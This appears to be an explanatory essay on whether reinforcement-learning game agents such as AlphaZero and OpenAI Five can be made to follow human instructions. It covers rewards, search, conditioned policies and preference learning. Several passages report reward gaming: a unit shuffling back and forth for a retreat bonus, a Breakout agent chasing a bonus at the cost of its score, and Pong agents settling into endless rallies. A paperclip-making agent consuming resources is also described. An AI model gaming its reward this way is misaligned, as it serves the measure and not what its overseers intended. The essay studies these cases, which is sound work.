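# Whether Game-Playing Agents Trained by Reinforcement Learning Can Be Steered by Human Instructions

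## How game agents learn, and where an instruction can enter

A game-playing agent is a computer program that picks moves in a game. Reinforcement learning is one way to produce such a program. The program plays and receives a score, and a training procedure adjusts it to make high-scoring play more likely. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. According to Plaat (2026) in *Learning to Play*, specialists at the time thought that level of play was at least ten years away. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists other landmarks. Libratus and DeepStack beat professionals at no-limit poker, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2, and AlphaStar reached the Grandmaster rank in StarCraft II. More recently, Ataraxos reached a level far above human play in Stratego, a board game with concealed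 pieces.

Developers trained these programs to win, and getting one to do something else on request is a different problem. Silver and Sutton are enthusiastic about this kind of training, but in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* they concede that pursuing a single reward does not, on the surface, produce a system that people can reliably steer towards whatever behaviour they want.

### Reward, policy and value in a small game

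A game small enough to work out by hand can illustrate the basic ideas. Two players each have one unit on a long strip of squares. On each turn, a player advances one square, holds, or retreats one square. A unit attacks by advancing into the enemy unit. The attacker dies if a die roll comes up 1, and otherwise the defender dies. The survivor wins. If both units are alive after forty turns, the game is a draw.

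The *reward* is the number that the agent is trained to maximize over a game. Plaat notes that in two-player board games, designers commonly set it to +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any position before the end. The *policy* is the learned rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. It is written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in state s. The *value function* is the agent's learned estimate of the reward still to come from a given position. The action value Q(s, a) is the same estimate for taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards.

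Suppose the two units stand side by side and it is the agent's turn. Against a flawless opponent the three moves have these values:

| Move | What follows | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack | The agent wins on five rolls in six (5/6 − 1/6) | +2/3 |
| Retreat | One empty square lies between the units. Whoever steps into it gives the other side the first attack, so neither does, and the game is a draw | 0 |
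| Hold | The opponent attacks first | −2/3 |

A policy that maximises reward will attack. If a person watching the game tells the unit to retreat, obeying lowers the agent's expected reward by two thirds of a point, because the agent gives up a five-in-six chance of winning for a certain draw.

Nobody hands the agent the table. It has to arrive at the numbers by playing, and one standard method, temporal-difference learning, does so with the update

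V(s) ← V(s) + α[R′ + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next position, R′ is the reward on reaching it, α is a small learning rate, and γ is a discount on later rewards, which is 1 in games like this. If every estimate starts at 0 and α is 0.1, the first winning attack from the side-by-side position raises that position's estimate to 0.1. A second win raises it to 0.19, and a loss lowers it. After many attacks it hovers around 2/3. In a large game, a table with one entry per position would not fit in any computer's memory, so a neural network takes the position as input and produces the value, the move probabilities, or both. Policy-gradient methods, which are widely used, directly adjust the network's weights so that moves that turned out better than expected become more probable.

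In *self-play*, the agent trains against current or past copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. At first both copies move at random, and holding next to the enemy is fairly safe because the enemy attacks only one time in three. As attacking becomes more common, holding gets worse, and its estimated value falls towards −2/3. The agent can also forget how to beat strategies that its latest copy no longer uses. To reduce this risk, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had OpenAI Five play 20% of its training games against older versions of itself.

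### Adding search: Go and chess

A trained policy can answer a position at once. A program can also look ahead before it moves, and in Go this makes a very large difference. AlphaGo Zero, which Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, trained without any human games, has one network with two outputs: a probability for each move, p, and an estimate v of who will win. Before each move in training the program ran 1,600 simulated lines of play, which took about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the largest

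Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

where P is the network's probability for the move, N counts how often the search has tried it, the sum runs over all the moves available in that position, c is a constant that sets how much the search explores, and Q is the average of the values found beyond it. The Q term favours moves that have gone well so far. The remaining term favours moves that the network rates highly and the search has hardly tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once, and the program folds that value into the Q of every move on the path. This procedure is Monte Carlo tree search. At the end the program chooses according to the visit counts. In the strip game, simulations through "attack" would come back averaging about 2/3, those through "retreat" about 0, and the visits would pile up on "attack".

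The search also serves as the teacher. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + k‖θ‖²

where z is the actual result of the game, π is here the set of move probabilities that the search produced, and the last term, with k a small constant, keeps the weights from growing large. So the network learns to predict both the winner and the conclusions of its own look-ahead. A better network then makes the next round of search stronger.

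Silver and colleagues also measured how much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from searching ahead. On the Elo scale, where a gap of 200 points means the stronger side wins about 75% of games, the network rated 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. Much of the playing strength therefore comes from a procedure that runs during the game, outside the network, where a person can access it. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the successor, AlphaZero, which uses the same scheme for chess, shogi and Go, with draws counted as 0. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish, then a leading chess program.

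### Counterfactual regret minimisation: poker

Poker, unlike Go, hides some information from each player. The strip game would too if each player secretly drew a strong or a weak unit at the start. If only strong units attacked, an opponent could infer a unit's strength from its behaviour and respond accordingly. *Student of Games* (2021) makes the general point that a player must act without revealing its private information, usually by choosing moves at random in the right proportions.

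Simple self-play can have trouble finding those proportions. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent facing a copy of itself that favours rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again as the copy adapts. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) describes such dynamics as generally cycling, diverging or turning chaotic rather than settling at a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

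Poker programs have mostly used a different kind of self-play, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) defines *regret* as the gap between the reward a player has accumulated and the reward that the best fixed action would have earned in hindsight. CFR calculates regret separately at each decision point, which is defined by everything the player can know at that moment. At the decision point "my unit is weak and the enemy is next to it", for example, the algorithm works out what attacking, retreating and holding would each have earned against the opponent's current strategy, and subtracts what the player's current mixture of moves earned. It weights each difference by how likely chance and the opponent's play were to lead to that point, and adds the result to a running total for that move. If the totals are +3 for attack, +1 for retreat and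 −2 for hold, a common rule has the player attack three quarters of the time and retreat one quarter of the time in the next round. CFR has to store one such total for every pair of decision point and move, according to *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (2012).

In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of the strategies that counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) produces over all rounds converges to a Nash equilibrium. A later variant, CFR+, played a key part in solving two-player limit hold'em poker. In its basic form, CFR compares all the moves at each decision point, including those it did not play, and keeps the average strategy, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner learns from the moves it tried and keeps its latest policy.

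Researchers disagree about how much the contrast matters once neural networks replace the tables. *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2018), which made that replacement, claimed that most popular reinforcement learning algorithms fail to reach good policies in games with hidden information, in theory and in practice. Rudolph and colleagues tested this claim with 7,000 training runs on five games and found that neural methods built on CFR and related ideas did not outperform well-tuned policy-gradient methods. The older claim therefore looks too strong, though the five games are much smaller than full poker. Both approaches search for play that does well in the game, and neither includes a step where a person's instructions can enter.

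### What the agent receives

The inputs to AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero have no place for an instruction either. At each move AlphaGo Zero's network receives seventeen 19-by-19 grids of zeros and ones. Eight show its own stones at the current and previous seven time steps, eight show the opponent's, and one records whose turn it is. AlphaZero's chess network receives 119 grids, which cover the pieces, repeated positions, the colour to play, the move count, castling rights and the count towards the fifty-move draw. In the strip game the equivalent inputs would be the positions of the two units, the turn number and the side to move, so the agent would have no way to receive an instruction such as "retreat".

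OpenAI Five comes closest to an exception. A few of the roughly 16,000 numbers it received at each step encoded "lane assignments", parts of the map that the training system assigned to each character at random. The agent received a penalty of 0.15 for each second a character was in the wrong lane. Berner and colleagues introduced these assignments to make the agent explore more varied play, not to let a teammate give it orders.

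### Five places where a person can act

A person who wants the unit to retreat can still change the reward, the training data, the policy's inputs, the search or the list of allowed moves, or the network's internal activations.

The most direct way to steer an agent is to change its reward, since everything else in training follows from it. Suppose the developers add a bonus, given once per game, for retreating from an adjacent enemy. A bonus of 0.5 changes nothing, because attacking is still worth 0.67, but a bonus of 0.7 makes retreating the better choice. If they give 0.7 for every backward step, however, the agent can earn far more by shuffling back and forth out of the enemy's reach than by winning. That would be *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the reward as written while missing what its author wanted. Silver and Sutton propose making the reward itself adjustable, with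 a neural network that takes in the user's stated goal and feedback and selects which measurements to reward. They sketch this idea but report no experiment.

An instruction can also enter through the training data. The versions of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui and Lee Sedol first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through self-play. Training a policy to copy recorded human actions is called *behaviour cloning*, and recordings of players who retreat on a signal could teach a unit to do the same. However, imitation can produce a weaker player. When the AlphaGo Zero team trained a network of the same design on human games, it predicted professional moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player defeated it within the first 24 hours of training.

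Developers can also give the policy an extra input, such as a number c that is 1 while an order to retreat is in force and 0 otherwise. This makes it a *conditioned policy*, π(a|s, c). A *style parameter* is an input that varies along a scale and sets how strongly the agent shows some behaviour, such as caution. If the reward still depends only on winning, c carries no useful information, and training does not push the network to respond to it. Developers therefore have to make the reward or the data depend on c, for example by giving the retreat bonus only while c is 1.

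A person can steer a trained agent by changing its search or its list of allowed moves. AlphaZero already sets the probability of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest, and a person could use the same step to rule out "attack" while the instruction applies. Of the two moves left, retreating is worth 0 and holding −2/3, so the program retreats without any retraining. A milder version would subtract a penalty from the Q of attacking moves during the search. Strong programs such as KataGo in Go and Pluribus in poker search while they play, so there is an opportunity to intervene in practice. However, the network learned its value estimates from games in which it was free to attack, so under a lasting ban those estimates will be too optimistic.

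Activations are the intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output for each position. In principle, a person could find a pattern of activations that occurs when the agent retreats, then add it while the network runs to try to make the agent retreat. There is some evidence that such patterns exist. Berner and colleagues trained small additional networks to predict from OpenAI Five's internal state, for instance, whether a character would soon help to destroy a particular building. But a pattern that can be read this way may not control behaviour, and the only way to find out is to change the activations and watch what the agent does.

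### Steering and command-following

An *instruction* here is a person's request, in words or as a setting, about what the agent should do or how. *Steering* means changing the agent's behaviour in the requested direction by any method, and all five interventions can do this. *Command-following* is narrower and means acting as instructed even when the instruction lowers the chance of winning.

A unit that steps back after someone says "retreat" may not be following the command. If there is one empty square between the two units, retreating and holding both lead to a draw, so an agent with no input for orders may retreat anyway, and its apparent compliance is a coincidence. Or the developers may have retrained the agent with a penalty for attacking, so that it backs away from every adjacent enemy whether or not anyone has given an order. In that case the developers have steered the agent through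 training, but a person at the keyboard has no control over it during the game.

Command-following can be tested by running the same position with and without the order, with the units placed side by side so that retreating lowers the agent's chance of winning. If the agent attacks without the order and retreats with it, the order made the difference. An agent trained with a reward for obeying still counts as following the order, even though it maximises its reward by retreating, because the definition concerns the chance of winning the game and not the reward collected. If the order works by striking out the attack move, the answer depends on whether "the agent" means the whole program, which follows the order, or only the network inside it, which would attack as before.

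How much the agent loses by obeying also depends on its opponent. Against a flawless opponent, it loses two thirds of a point. A careless opponent might step forward into the gap, and if the order has lapsed by then, the agent can attack a turn later and lose nothing.

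## The view that an agent trained only to win cannot be instructed

The simplest view is that people cannot instruct a game-playing agent trained only to win, because training did not reward it for following instructions. Programs such as AlphaZero have no input for instructions. Developers could add one, but on this view an agent whose reward comes only from the game would learn to ignore it.

### The argument

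The argument has four premises:

- Training finds a policy with the highest expected reward against the players the agent meets.
- The reward depends on what happens in the game and not on the command.
- The command carries no information about the hidden state of the game beyond what the agent has already observed.
- Nothing else in the game reacts to the command. The rules, the opponents and any teammates behave the same way whatever it is.

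It follows that some optimal policy ignores the command. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. Write h for everything the agent has observed about the game, s for the full state of the game including the hidden parts, and c for the commands so far. On the last move, the expected reward for action a is

Q(h, c, a) = Σ P(s | h, c) · R(s, a)

where the sum runs over the states that are consistent with h. The reward R does not contain c. Since the command adds no information, P(s | h, c) equals P(s | h). So c drops out, and the same action is best whatever the command was. If several actions tie, the agent can take whichever comes first on a fixed list. The value of reaching the last move therefore does not depend on c either. One move earlier, the expected reward is an average over the positions that might come next, and c drops out of that average for the same reasons. Repeating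 this step back to the opening gives a policy that never consults the command and that no other policy beats.

The conclusion holds for at least one optimal policy, but not necessarily all, because two moves can be equally good. When one empty square separates the units in the strip game, an agent could obey "retreat" without reducing its chance of winning, though training does nothing to encourage this. When the units are side by side, every optimal policy attacks, whatever the order.

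Real training never quite reaches an optimal policy, so the proof describes the direction in which training pushes the agent. Suppose a half-trained network retreats when the command input is 1. Each time it does so next to an enemy, it loses two thirds of a point compared with attacking, and the next update makes retreating on that input less likely. An agent trained on random commands in MiniRTS, a small strategy game, did end up ignoring them.

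The view also depends on how other players behave. If four teammates have learned to go left when they hear "left", the fifth may do best to go with them, because a group wins fights that a lone player would lose. The fifth player is then using the command to coordinate, and the team would do equally well if every player took "left" to mean right.

### Commands that carry information

The argument does not apply when the person knows something that the agent does not. Suppose the enemy unit in the strip game is secretly strong one time in four. An attack on a weak unit succeeds on five rolls in six, as before, but an attack on a strong unit fails on five rolls in six. Retreating still secures a draw. With no further information, attacking scores 3/4 · 2/3 − 1/4 · 2/3 = 1/3 on average, so the agent attacks. Now suppose a person can see the enemy's strength and calls "retreat" when the unit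 is strong and "attack" when it is weak. An agent that obeys this person averages 2/3 against weak units and 0 against strong ones, or 1/2 overall, which is a sixth of a point more per game than it would score by always attacking.

Whether the agent should obey depends on how reliable the person is. If the person is right with probability q and says "retreat", the enemy is strong with probability q/(3 − 2q). Retreating is the better move when that probability is above one half, which requires q to be above 3/4. An optimal agent would obey someone who is right 90% of the time and ignore someone who is right 60% of the time. If the person were wrong 90% of the time, the agent would do the opposite of every order, since "attack" would mean that the enemy is probably strong.

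An agent trained only to win can treat an instruction as evidence about how to win, much as a sailor treats a weather forecast. This falls short of following commands, because the agent never gives up any chance of winning to do as it was told. A person who wants a unit to retreat for a reason unrelated to winning can't get the agent to do it this way. The agent also can learn how reliable a person is only from games in which that person took part, and pure self-play has none.

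### What the agent does not know about people

Jan Leike wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that, a few years earlier, general AI had seemed likely to come from agents trained from scratch on a wide range of games. Such agents would be aligned to simple scores, such as survival or winning, and would have learned little about human values. Their developers would have to write an objective that reflects what people want, and would probably also have to teach the agents what people care about and how they think, which the games had never required. Leike considered language models a much easier starting point because they already contain detailed knowledge of human preferences and their objectives are quite malleable.

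The proof above concerns the agent's incentives, and it no longer applies if developers make the reward depend on the command, the approach Silver and Sutton favour. Leike's point about knowledge would still stand. A reward for obeying "retreat" can teach a unit to connect one input with one movement, but an order such as "let the beginner on our team have some fun" requires knowledge of beginners and of fun, which an agent cannot learn by playing on a strip of squares.

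So Leike's argument is weak when the instructions are a short list of orders about where to go or how much risk to take, and strong when they are open-ended requests. He offered it as a reason for optimism about language models and did not test it on a game agent. The same essay also contains some evidence against it. He recalls that training agents on human preferences worked "pretty well" on Atari video games, although he had thought it reasonably likely to fail.

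### OpenAI Five and its reward

OpenAI Five is a useful test of this view because its developers published so much about it. Five copies of one neural network, with about 159 million adjustable weights, each controlled one of the five characters, or heroes, on a Dota 2 team. The network chose an action about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game. Training lasted ten months. By OpenAI's count, the agent had played about 45,000 years of Dota against itself before its final match in April 2019, when it beat OG, the reigning world champions, two games to none.

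Strictly speaking, its developers did not train it only to win. Berner and colleagues describe a *shaped* reward, which adds payments for intermediate results that human players generally consider good. They wrote most of it at the start of the project, from their own familiarity with the game. Some of the entries were:

| Event | Reward |
| --- | --- |
| Winning the game | +5 |
| Destroying an enemy barracks | +6 |
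| Destroying an outer tower | +2.25 |
| Gaining one unit of gold | +0.006 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Each second in the wrong lane | −0.15 |

The reward for killing an enemy was negative because a kill also brought gold and experience, which were rewarded separately, and the developers thought the total was too high. They also multiplied every reward except the one for the final result by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play. After half an hour, destroying a barracks was worth about 1.3, well below the 5 for winning. They then subtracted the enemy team's average reward, so that the two teams could not both gain by cooperating.

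In a smaller experiment, the team removed the intermediate rewards and kept only the one for the result of the game. The agent still learned, but much more slowly. It reached 155 on TrueSkill, a rating scale on which a hand-written program scored about 105 and the version that beat OG scored 254.

The argument requires only that the reward be independent of the command, so it still applies to an agent trained with the shaped reward. A hero that spared a tower at a teammate's request would have lost the reward for destroying it as well as some chance of victory.

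The developers controlled how selfish the heroes were through a number they called *team spirit*, written τ. If a hero earned ρᵢ by its own actions and the team's average was ρ̄, training used the reward

rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τρ̄

Suppose one hero earns 5 and its four teammates earn nothing, so the average is 1. With τ = 0, the hero keeps all 5. With τ = 0.3, it receives 3.8 and each teammate receives 0.3. With τ = 1, all five receive 1, so a hero benefits equally from its own gain and a teammate's. Berner and colleagues raised τ from 0.3 to 1 during training because at first the heroes learned basic fighting skills faster when each was rewarded mainly for its own actions.

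The team briefly made team spirit, τ, a setting that a person could have controlled. In each game, they drew τ at random from four values and gave the agent an input that showed which value applied, hoping to see some very selfless games and some very selfish ones. The agent had a reason to respond to this style parameter because the reward changed with it. The team soon decided that the randomisation was not helping and fixed the input at one value. With longer training, the parameter might have let someone choose before a match how selfish the heroes should be.

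### Lane assignments

Three paths, or lanes, connect the two bases in Dota 2. At one stage of the project, the five heroes kept moving down a single lane together and fighting whoever they met, which gave up the resources in the other two. The developers responded by assigning heroes to lanes at random. OpenAI (2018) explains that they penalized heroes for leaving their assigned lanes only in training, and only until a randomly chosen moment in each game.

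The argument for ignoring commands does not apply here, because the agent received the lane assignment as an input and its reward depended on it. The agent therefore had a reason to comply, unless it could gain more reward by disobeying. Before the adjustments for time and team spirit, the penalty for fifteen seconds in the wrong lane was 2.25, the same size as the reward for destroying an outer tower. A hero that could destroy one with a ten-second detour would still have had a net gain from disobeying.

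Berner and colleagues tested whether the assignments improved the agent's play and found little benefit. They did not measure how closely the heroes kept to their lanes, and they report no match in which a person chose the lanes. The experiment therefore does not establish that OpenAI Five followed even simple orders like these. It does show that such an order would have required only three input numbers and one line in the reward table.

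### Scripts and surgery

Hand-written rules, not the network, chose which abilities a hero improved, which items it bought and which of those it kept ready for use. Other rules steered the courier, a unit that carries items from the shop. The developers could change any of these rules by editing a script. In a Reddit question-and-answer session, team member nadipity said that the team told the bots what to buy after comparing win rates under different scripts.

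A script determined what the heroes bought, but it did not control how they used those items. It supplied them with wards, which reveal part of the map, and the heroes sometimes placed four on the same spot. Another developer in nadipity's session offered the theory that the agent was clearing space for more valuable items. If so, the learned policy was working around a scripted decision that hindered it.

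The developers also changed the network itself during training. The game's publisher kept releasing new versions, and the team kept adding inputs and actions. Starting again each time would have taken too long, so they used a set of techniques they called *surgery*, which let them alter the network without losing its skill. To add an input, they extended the relevant table of weights W with zeros:

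Ŵ = [W 0]

The weights on the new input start at zero, so at first the altered network plays exactly as before. If the input helps the agent earn reward, training moves those weights away from zero.

If the developers of OpenAI Five had used surgery to add a "retreat" input to the finished agent, the input would have had no effect at first. Further training would not have consistently pushed the input's weights towards retreating as long as the reward did not depend on it. If the developers had also rewarded the agent for retreating on the signal, this world-class player might have learned to respond to it without starting over. Nobody tried this, but the team made more than twenty comparable changes, including a move to a new version of the game eight days before the match against OG.

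Repeated alteration did limit the agent's strength. Berner and colleagues later trained a second agent from scratch on the final version of the game. Training took two months and about a fifth of the computing power used for the original, and the new agent beat the original in more than 98% of games. They concluded that the original had levelled off at a lower skill than an agent trained from scratch could reach.

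All of these methods let developers steer the agent, and some worked very well, but none let a player tell a hero what to do during a match. When someone in nadipity's session asked whether the bots could learn to win in ways other than attacking as a group of five, a developer said they could, but the team had left the agent to discover its strategies through training.

### Playing alongside people

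At the event where OpenAI Five beat OG, OpenAI also presented a cooperative mode, in which people played on the same team as copies of the agent. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* describes well-known Dota 2 personalities playing with three bots on their side. Copies of the agent had controlled every hero in training, so the bots had never had a human teammate. OpenAI wrote that it was "very surprised this worked as well as it did". The company had considered a cooperative match the year before and assumed it would need dedicated training.

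An earlier hint came in June 2018, when Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told The Verge that a person who took the place of one bot for fun had felt "so well-supported". At the 2019 event, the Dota 2 presenter Sheever said that a bot on her team had given its life trying to help her, as if it trusted that she knew what she was doing.

A less flattering explanation is team spirit. By the end of training τ was 1, so a hero lost nothing by dying if the team gained at least as much from its death as it lost. The agent had also trained only with copies of itself, skilled teammates whose attacks were usually worth joining. A policy trained this way will tend to support a human who charges into a fight, whether or not the charge is wise.

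The humans influenced the bots by moving. The inputs that Berner and colleagues list include each ally's position, health and current animation, but not chat messages or the map signals that human players use to call for help. A teammate's advance matters to the agent because it changes the game. Joining an attack already under way is more likely to succeed than attacking alone, so an agent trained to win should respond to the advance as it would to an informative command.

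To test whether the bots take instructions, we need cases where the human wants something the reward doesn't favor. Suppose the bots are winning a fight and their human teammate wants them to withdraw, perhaps to make the game last longer. The human can walk away, and the bots may follow if the fight now looks too risky with four players. If it still looks good, the reward favors staying, and the human can't make them leave. None of the published accounts of the cooperative mode describes such a case. Testers told OpenAI that they felt supported and had fun, but they could have felt this way even if the bots never gave up anything for them except an occasional life.

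The largest set of games with people came from OpenAI Five Arena, which was open to the public from 18 to 21 April 2019. In competitive mode, 3,193 teams played the agent 7,257 times, and it won all but 42 games, or 99.4%. Berner and colleagues credited the agent with a win in the 3,140 games that the humans abandoned. Without those games, the rate is still 99.0%. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* gives a total of 42,729 games in both modes, which leaves about 35,500 cooperative ones. During the Arena, a developer said in nadipity's session that the team had not fully researched how the agent behaved in cooperative games.

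The players could not teach the agent anything either, because the developers had frozen its weights before the Arena opened. Learning from these games would probably have changed little. The agent played 10.7 years of games against humans, according to GamesBeat, which is about one four-thousandth of what it had already played against itself. A developer remarked that human games would be drowned out under the existing training process.

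The cooperative mode does not refute the argument about commands, since everyone on the team wanted the same result. It does count against a broader, pessimistic view that often accompanies the argument, that an agent that has only ever played itself will be useless or baffling to people unless someone trains it to work with them. OpenAI's own developers had assumed something similar and were wrong. The cooperative mode also shows that Leike's point about knowledge applies less widely. OpenAI Five had no information about human society, but it could still be a welcome teammate because the rules of Dota 2 already defined what counted as help.

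## The view that changing the reward is enough

If an agent ignores commands because they don't affect its reward, the obvious remedy is to make them affect it. On this view, the kind of training that produced AlphaZero could also produce an agent that follows instructions, provided someone can express a person's wishes as a numerical reward.

Silver and Sutton intend their reward network for agents in general. The network turns a user's goal and feedback into a reward. It might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. From time to time the user reports how satisfied they are, and the system uses these reports to adjust the network.

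Silver and Sutton want the measurements to be *grounded*, meaning that they record what an action led to rather than what an expert expected of it. For example, a person's rating of a cake is grounded if they have eaten the cake rather than only read the recipe. If experts grade each of an agent's moves, the agent cannot discover a strategy that the experts underrate. AlphaZero had no such graders and found new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play.

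### The two levels in the strip game

Suppose the user of the strip game types "play it safe". The system records two signals in each game. The first, x₁, is the result: +1, 0 or −1. The second, x₂, is 1 if the unit retreated from an adjacent enemy at least once, and 0 otherwise. The reward network turns the request into two weights, and at the end of the game the agent receives

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

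At the lower level, the agent plays many games and learns the policy π_w that earns the most reward under the current weights. At the upper level, the system looks for the weights whose policy pleases the user most:

w* = arg max E[u | π_w]

where u is the user's satisfaction with a game. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation.

Suppose the network starts with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.3. When the units stand side by side, attacking a flawless opponent is worth 2/3 and retreating is worth 0.3, so the trained unit attacks and dies in one game out of six. The user wanted it to survive, and is satisfied with the other five games. The system then tries w₂ = 0.7. Retreating is now the better move, so the retrained unit retreats, and every game ends in a draw with the unit alive. The user is satisfied every time, so the system keeps the new weight.

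This arrangement is attractive because nobody has to watch the lower level, which may play thousands of games for each setting of the weights. The upper level needs only ratings, though more than the example suggests. After six games, there is still a one-in-three chance that the attacking unit has never died, in which case the user would rate both policies equally.

Changing the reward is also slow. A new reward weight affects the unit only through further training, so a person who calls "retreat" on turn 12 gets no response on turn 13. Responding that quickly would require a policy conditioned on the request and trained under many different requests. Silver and Sutton avoid part of the problem by assuming an agent that never stops learning.

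Continual learning is also their answer to a badly chosen reward. If an agent told to make paperclips began to use up the world's resources, the system would respond to signs of human concern by changing the reward before the damage was complete. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise those goals when someone exploits them, and they accept that it offers "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

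Silver and Sutton have both since founded companies to build agents of this kind. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence in London, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, reports that three of the six worked with Silver on AlphaStar, but gives no detail on how users would set the reward. Huang and Lin, who are investors in the company, write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that its system will discover all knowledge through its own experience, without pre-training. If the reward network also had no pre-training, it would have to learn what "play it safe" means from ratings alone. Sutton has cofounded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that keep learning from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

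### Instructions as bonus rewards

Researchers were turning human wishes into rewards for game agents well before this proposal. *Beating Atari with Natural Language Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Kaplan, Sauer and Sosa, 2017) did this with English sentences. Its main test was Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must climb ladders, jump to a rope and avoid a skull before earning any points. A standard policy-gradient agent scored 0 after playing for 72 hours and seeing more than 200 million frames.

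Kaplan and colleagues first trained a pair of networks to judge whether an instruction had been carried out. One network turned two successive frames of the game into a short list of numbers, and the other did the same for a sentence such as "Climb down the ladder". Training pushed the dot product of the two lists above zero when the sentence described what had just happened, and below zero otherwise. The networks trained on 15,000 frames from the researchers' own play, which a program had labelled.

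The agent then received a list of instructions for getting through the first level. Whenever the dot product for the current instruction became positive, the agent got a small bonus and moved on to the next instruction. It also received the current instruction as an input, so this was a conditioned policy. After 10 million frames it scored 500, while the best of seven other methods scored 76. After 60 million frames it scored 3,500, while the top entry on a public leaderboard scored 2,500. Kaplan and colleagues point out that the comparison is uneven, since the other agents had no instructions. An agent that earned bonuses for exploring had reached 6,600 without instructions, though it trained for 100 million frames.

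Some evidence suggests that the agent learned what the instructions meant. It took a long time to get down its first ladder, because it had to discover that it needed to hold the same key throughout, but it often got down later ladders on the first try. The judging networks also remained accurate in a room that the researchers had left out of the training data. But the list of instructions was a walkthrough of the level, so following it was the way to score. Kaplan and colleagues did not test an instruction that would have lowered the agent's score.

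An earlier trial on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, comes closer to such a test. The agent earned a bonus for keeping the paddle under the ball and a penalty for losing a life. After 12,000 rounds of training, it scored more than three times as much as an agent trained without the bonus and penalty. By 36,000 rounds the two were level, and by 100,000 the agent with the bonus was worse. This is partly because the ball moves faster than the paddle can late in the game, so staying under it becomes less useful. The bonus was meant as guidance, but the agent kept pursuing it even though this lowered its score.

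### Bonuses that advise and bonuses that command

Developers can prevent this. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that a certain kind of bonus never changes which policy is best. The developer gives every position s a number Φ(s), and pays the agent

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. With γ = 1, the payments over a whole game add up to Φ(end) − Φ(start), because everything in between cancels. If Φ is 0 at the end of every game, the total is the same however the agent plays.

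In the strip game, let Φ be 0.7 when one empty square separates the units and 0 otherwise. Retreating from an adjacent enemy earns 0.7 and returning to it loses 0.7, so the unit cannot gain by moving back and forth. If it stays away, it loses the 0.7 when the game ends. Over the whole game, attacking is still worth 2/3 and retreating is worth 0. The bonus may help the agent learn faster, but it cannot make a fully trained agent retreat.

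A developer who wants obedience therefore has to give up this guarantee and use a reward that changes the best policy, such as the once-per-game bonus of 0.7.

### Rewards learned from comparisons

It is hard to write down a bonus for "drive considerately", but a person can usually tell which of two drives was the more considerate. Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues built on this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A person watches two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network r̂ learns to assign a reward to each moment so that the preferred clips get the higher totals. The model of the person's choice is

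P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r̂ over the two clips. If the sums are 2 and 1, the model gives the first clip a 73% chance. When the person chooses the second clip instead, training lowers R₁ and raises R₂. Meanwhile the agent is learning to maximise r̂, and it produces new clips for the person to judge.

The agents learned to play seven Atari games from about 5,500 human comparisons per game, without seeing the score. They performed nearly as well as agents trained on the real score in some games and much worse in others. In the racing game Enduro, they outperformed the score-trained agents because people gave the car credit for progress before it had learned to overtake.

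The same team also used comparisons to train a behavior that the game does not reward. Enduro awards points for passing other cars, but with about 1,300 comparisons, the researchers trained a car to drive level with the others, which it did for much of the game. This is good evidence that changing the reward can steer an agent away from winning. However, the car had only one way of driving and could not be told to race again, so this is not quite command-following as defined earlier.

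When the team collected all the comparisons at the start and did not update them as the agent improved, some agents learned strange habits. In Pong, an agent might avoid losing points without trying to win any, which led to endless rallies. Nobody could have objected to such play earlier because the early clips had not shown it. Collecting feedback throughout training, which Silver and Sutton also recommend, largely fixed the problem.

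### Rewards from manuals and language models

People tire of comparing clips, and researchers have looked for ways to get the same information from text. In *Read and Reap the Rewards*, Wu, Fan, Liang and colleagues (2023) took it from the official manuals of Atari games. Their system extracted the relevant passages, used a language model to decide whether touching an object was good or bad, and rewarded the agent accordingly. On Skiing, where the ordinary reward comes only at the end, their agent needed about a thousandth as many training frames as the previous best method.

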